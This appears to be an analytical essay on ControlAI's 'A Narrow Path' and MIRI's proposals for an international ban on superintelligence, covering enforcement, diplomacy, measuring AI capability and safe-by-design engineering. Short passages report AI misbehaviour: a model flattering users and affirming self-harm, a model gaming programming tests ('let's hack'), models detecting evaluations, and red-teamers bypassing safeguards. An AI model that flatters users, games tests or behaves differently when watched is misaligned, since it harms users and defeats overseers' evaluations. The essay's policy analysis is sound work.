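Any treaty would start with some countries outside it. MIRI proposes encouraging them to join by offering supervised access to members' computing clusters and helping poorer countries with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members also couldn't fund, host or teach forbidden research anywhere, which would make it harder to move a banned project abroad.

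Members could realistically deny chips to outsiders for now because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Chips also wear out, so an outsider's stock would shrink. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then attack the project's computers, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A member that left would have twelve months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and would face the same measures if it then began to race towards superintelligence.

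MIRI's post offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek forbidden weapons. North Korea is an awkward example because it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured severe sanctions and still built nuclear weapons. Other countries have lived with that failure, but by MIRI's reasoning nobody would survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

MIRI's threats of escalating attacks would also do little to deter the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and would together control the council that runs MIRI's agreement. Miotti, who is more direct about this difficulty, told the Future of Life Institute that the alternative to cooperation is war, and that governments should try cooperation first because forcing a nuclear power to stop is "quite tricky". He supports sanctions and rewards but proposes nothing like MIRI's escalating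 attacks, and the *A Narrow Path* launch post says the response should be coordinated and not "unilaterally imposed".

A Narrow Path cites the IAEA, the ban on biological weapons and the rapid prohibition of human cloning as evidence that cooperation can work. The biological weapons treaty is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

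### Diplomacy in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, is close to accepting these terms. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the game's terms, he believes that W is close to 1. He also insists that the United States is ahead, which in the model is a reason for it to pause. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that an American sprint to get there first could provoke China into racing.

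The United States and China also disagree about where to negotiate. According to Opinio Juris, the American AI Action Plan criticises "burdensome regulations" from bodies such as the United Nations and calls for countering Chinese influence in those bodies. In 2025, China proposed its own global AI cooperation organisation.

American and Chinese officials have held talks, but the US government also accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation would be a problem for a treaty as well as for trade negotiations. It can produce a capable model with less compute than its developer would otherwise need, so it weakens both compute thresholds and export controls on chips. The White House accord of September 2026 does little to help, since it is voluntary and binds no other government.

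Existing bodies perform only a few of the functions Phase 1 needs. In 2025 UN members agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could supply some of the shared expertise a commission would draw on. National safety institutes already test models, though Britain's has warned that its tests can't certify a system as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes giving an international network of these institutes the authority to pause dangerous development, a power they now lack. No international body inspects data centres for forbidden training runs, conducts advanced AI research on behalf of treaty members or judges whether a state has broken a limit on AI development.

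Progress on narrower questions has been slow. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many of the 2025 discussions were still about terminology and identifying concerns. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but in 2025 they still disagreed about whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description. Forty-two states said they were ready to negotiate, while others thought existing law was sufficient.

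Willing states could negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, China and Russia never joined either of those treaties. The bans have still done some good, but a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would not bind the countries most likely to build it.

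## Phase 2: the science required before transformative AI is built

Once the ban and the treaty system are secure, Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* would turn to the science that transformative AI needs. Researchers would develop a theory of intelligence, an accompanying metrology (science of measurement), and safe-by-design engineering, in which a system's safety follows from its design and doesn't depend only on later tests. Miotti also wants precise specifications of what each system may do.

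Miotti described only a rough standard for this research to the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers should know in advance how powerful a system will be, what it will be unable to do and how badly it can fail, just as the builders of a nuclear power station must show that heavy rain won't make it explode.

### What developers could build

Miotti calls transformative AI a tool and superintelligence a "successor species", which doesn't help an engineer much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) more usefully separates autonomy, generality and intelligence within a field. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ControlAI itself. AlphaFold has only intelligence, and a robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver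 would have both, but would pose little risk of escaping control because it could only drive. Systems with all three traits are the hardest to control.

Most of Miotti's examples of transformative AI lack autonomy and have limited generality, so they fit this scheme well. An AI office worker fits less well because it would need both autonomy and generality. Developers might get some of its value from many narrow systems, though connecting enough of them could recreate the general system that the plan forbids.

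Transformative AI means something very different in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, where it begins roughly when AI triples the speed of AI research labour. Earlier systems aren't expected to speed up safety work dramatically. *A Narrow Path* would ban a system that tripled research speed in this way, because it forbids AIs from improving other AIs. Phase 2's scientists would therefore work without the help that the roadmap relies on, but they would have more time, and narrow tools such as automated theorem provers.

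### Predicting abilities before training

Developers would use a mature theory of intelligence to predict, from their planned computing power, data and training method, a list of what the finished system could and couldn't do, with margins of error. The theory would succeed if predictions written down before training kept turning out right.

Suppose GUARD, the joint laboratory, wants to build a system that designs enzymes to break down plastic waste. The same skill could be used to design a poison, so the commission requires that no more than 1 in 1,000 deliberate attempts at misuse yield a workable poison. GUARD has to show that the system will meet this limit before training it. Its researchers train a series of much smaller versions, predict the misuse rate of each one and compare the predictions with the results. If their worst prediction was too low by a factor of 2.5, they should aim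 for a predicted rate of no more than 1 in 2,500 for the full system.

The interviewer doubted that theory has to come first, since engineers built steam engines, watched some fail and improved them long before anyone had a good theory of heat. Miotti replied that people can learn from an exploded factory or a crashed plane, but can't try again after a failure that kills everyone. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would set the atmosphere alight, because they already had a theory.

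He also exaggerated when he mentioned nuclear explosions several orders of magnitude larger than their designers expected. In the best-known case, the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. But an error of 2.5 times, made by people with an excellent theory, was enough to spread dangerous fallout over inhabited islands. A safety margin based on past errors protects against similar errors, but it may not help if the large enzyme designer gains an ability that none of the small versions had.

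Today's developers struggle with the easier task of describing a model they have already built. Casper and Mindermann recount that in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations missed how excessively GPT-4o flattered and agreed with people. The model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) writes that "we hardly understand" how AI works, and hopes that the physics of complex systems can help explain how large neural networks learn.

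### Measuring intelligence

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and thinks scientists can learn to measure it as they learned to measure temperature. People once compared temperatures by putting one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and only later developed reliable scales. For AI, scientists would have people and machines do the same real tasks and use the results to place them on a common scale. The scale would succeed if separate laboratories got the same reading and the reading predicted performance outside the test.

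He thinks current benchmarks are poor measures because developers train models to beat them, sometimes on the test questions themselves, and because harder questions mostly rank AIs against each other. He told the Future of Life Institute that policymakers need to know whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. He wants economists and government institutes to develop measures of how much of a job AI can do, starting from the plan's comparison with remote workers.

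Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that AI evaluation has little metrology, but his account suggests that the temperature comparison is optimistic. AI systems have many overlapping attributes and change as developers retrain them. Their performance also varies with the setting, and researchers have to infer most of what they care about from indirect signs. Perrier would combine physical metrology with the methods psychologists use to measure traits such as extraversion.

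He also draws on a mathematical theory that specifies when numbers can represent a quality at all. Researchers need to give each system A a number φ(A) such that

φ(A) ≥ φ(B) exactly when A is at least as capable as B

This works only if the comparisons are consistent, and they may not be. Take three imaginary systems:

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | A | B | C |
| Programming | B | C | A |
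| Persuasion | C | A | B |

If "more capable" means better at most tasks, AI system A could be more capable than B, B more capable than C, and C more capable than A. No scores assigned to the three systems could match those results. Regulators could give each task a weight, but the weights would determine which systems were legal, and every government would favour weights that suited its own companies.

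Even a consistent ranking wouldn't be enough for the safety margin that Miotti wants to borrow from bridge engineering. A margin such as "twenty per cent below the danger level" requires a scale with a true zero and equal units, like a load in tonnes, and a ranking has neither. The enzyme designer avoids this problem because its limit is a rate of success at one task. Such limits look much more achievable than a general scale of intelligence, but regulators would have to think of every dangerous task in advance. Perrier's paper outlines what a measurement theory would need but doesn't yet supply a scale.

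AI systems can also detect when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann describe how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the outputs of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results weren't reliable evidence about its alignment. This is a serious problem for Phase 2, because a measurement that works only on systems too weak to detect it would fail just when regulators needed it.

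### Specifying the limits and designing for them

A specification states what people want from a system precisely enough to check. It succeeds if nobody can find behaviour that satisfies the wording but defeats its purpose. "Never design a poison" fails because many useful substances are poisonous at some dose. A user could also get around this rule by dividing a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. AI systems exploit loose wording too. In one documented case, a model wrote "let's hack" and then passed its programming tests without solving the problems. People also disagree about what AI should do. Casper and Mindermann call this disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, though voting and similar procedures can produce rules that most people accept.

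Once engineers have a specification, they can sometimes prove that a system meets it. Miotti cites software for military helicopters and nuclear plants as precedents. For AI, he would start by proving properties of core components under stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. He points to David Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio's work on a specification language at ARIA, a British government research agency. Their programme, Safeguarded AI, set out to combine a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier that checks whether a proposed action meets that specification.

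In 2024 Miotti was encouraged by AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements. AI has become far better at formal proof since then, so the main obstacle is now probably modeling the surroundings rather than finding the proof. For example, a proof that an enzyme is harmless would depend on a model of the human body, and it would be worthless if the model left out the organ that the enzyme damages.

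Safe-by-design engineering uses the specification and the theory to build a system whose structure keeps it within the limit. An outside engineer should be able to work out the limit from the design, and tests on the finished system should confirm it. GUARD might keep toxicology out of the enzyme designer's training data, give the designer no means of ordering materials, and check every design with a simple program that engineers have verified line by line. Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment that provides some evidence for the first measure. Developers removed text about biological hazards before training, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models that developers had tried to make safe after training.

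Design matters because testing can't easily show that something is very rare. If testers make n independent attempts at misuse and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the enzyme designer meets its limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail. A limit of one in a million, which seems more suitable for a catastrophe, takes about three million. These figures also hold only if the testers are as inventive as real attackers. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

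Casper and Mindermann conclude that developers can't yet use quantitative methods to give strong assurances about the most capable models. Researchers are trying to convert what a model has learned into readable code, and to assemble systems from small verified parts. Some companies supplement their tests by examining a model's internal workings, but it's unclear whether this works better than simpler methods. An AI system that designs enzymes and has partial guarantees looks feasible within a few years, but a general system with guarantees doesn't.

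Like the safety research planned for MAGIC, this science could do harm if it leaked. Ganguli wants a science that "explains and improves" how intelligence emerges, but explaining it is hard to separate from improving it. Casper and Mindermann similarly worry that methods for using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones could let developers go beyond what people can monitor. Phase 2 would need rules on publication from the start, and those rules would slow the open checking that a new science depends on.

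### Who would decide that the science is ready

The treaty system's Executive Board is the most likely judge of whether Phase 2 has succeeded. The full plan models the board on the UN Security Council. Major states and supranational organisations would hold permanent seats with vetoes, and a two-thirds majority of a larger council would elect the other members. At the November 2024 webinar, a questioner quoted this description and feared that the vetoes would make wide compliance impossible and leave other states economically marginal. Wood reproduced the question on his blog, dw2. Robert Whitfield, the panelist from the One World Trust, answered that governments could agree on a treaty with vetoes much sooner than one without them. He suggested using one with vetoes for Phase 0 and negotiating a stronger agreement for the long term.

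In Phase 2, if GUARD needed the board's approval for each more powerful system, any permanent member could use its veto to block one. But if GUARD could continue until the board voted to stop it, a member could veto the stop and keep development going. Requiring approval is safer, though a member could then block a safe system just because a rival would gain more from it.

The board would also need a test. It could have GUARD submit sealed predictions for a series of systems well below the legal limit, then ask an independent team to train and examine them. A long run of accurate predictions would be good evidence, while one badly wrong prediction would mean GUARD had to rework the theory. Even then, the test would cover only the abilities that somebody had thought to list. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that researchers "won't necessarily gain much confidence about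 the exact level of risk". If that is right, the board can't simply wait for the risk to fall below an agreed number, and will have to make a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

### Whether the halt has an exit

A common objection to long halts is that nobody knows how they end. Phase 2 is ControlAI's answer, but it depends on the science succeeding. If twenty years passed without a breakthrough, governments would still not know how to control superintelligence, which would by then be much cheaper to build.

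The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo faces the same difficulty in his Plan A. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Kokotajlo thinks the problem is probably solvable, but not in time on the world's present course.

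A defender of the halt can reply that today's governments needn't settle this. A body meeting in the 2040s would know far more about AI, so it would be odd to bind it to a timetable written today. Wood takes roughly this view. He would allow a move to a single builder if the science goes well, and he would have the agreement acknowledge from the start that members may need to extend the halt to all major improvements in AI if it goes badly.

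This seems a fair reply, provided the treaty specifies what happens if the later body can't agree. A ban that expires after twenty years unless members renew it would give the advantage to whichever state most wanted to race, while one that lasts until members vote to lift it would leave time for the science to catch up. The launch post's promise to prevent superintelligence "for the next 20 years" doesn't make clear which kind ControlAI intends.

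One commenter on the launch post agreed with the summary but thought a later phase should probably be human intelligence augmentation. The argument for doing this before building any advanced AI is that controlling it may be too hard for people as they are now, and that more intelligent researchers would still have human motives. But augmentation would be slow. Children born from embryos selected in the first year of the twenty-year halt would be about nineteen when it ended, so they would contribute little before the 2050s. Methods for adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that any of them produces a large gain. Enhancement could also give its first adopters an advantage over everyone else, which is one of the dangers the treaty is meant to reduce. It makes more sense as insurance alongside Phase 2, in case the halt has to last much longer, than as a condition for starting.

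### Sharing the benefits

Miotti says that transformative AI concentrates power by default, because whoever controls it can automate large amounts of labour and so gain economic and military strength. His remedy is GUARD's promise to share with treaty members whatever it has proved safe. He sees this as a credible commitment that no single state will take sole control of the technology.

Taking Nigeria's perspective, the interviewer asked whether the country would receive GUARD's discoveries, since many of them could be used for both good and harm. Miotti accepted that a more powerful AlphaFold could help someone create new pathogens. GUARD would therefore release some results openly and others only through restricted channels, for example to member governments. Like the vetting planned for MAGIC, this would leave Nigeria unsure what it would receive.

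Miotti leaves it to later democratic decisions how to divide the wealth and which jobs people should refuse to automate. Plan A, by contrast, would sell a limited supply of permits to use computing power and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Wood would guarantee a substantial share of what AI produces to countries that give up some of their AI ambitions, and would write the guarantee into international institutions.

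Wood also sees that the promise has to be believable early on. He argues that halting all AI improvement would make agreement much harder to win, because nobody would then expect today's systems to lead to cheap energy or better medicine. A slow Phase 2 would also make agreement harder. GUARD might have little to share for ten or fifteen years, and until then most of the gains would come from narrow AI made by private companies, many of them American or Chinese. Miotti's commitment covers what GUARD produces, so a country such as Nigeria would have good reason to ask for a share of those companies' gains too, or at least cheap access to their products, before signing.
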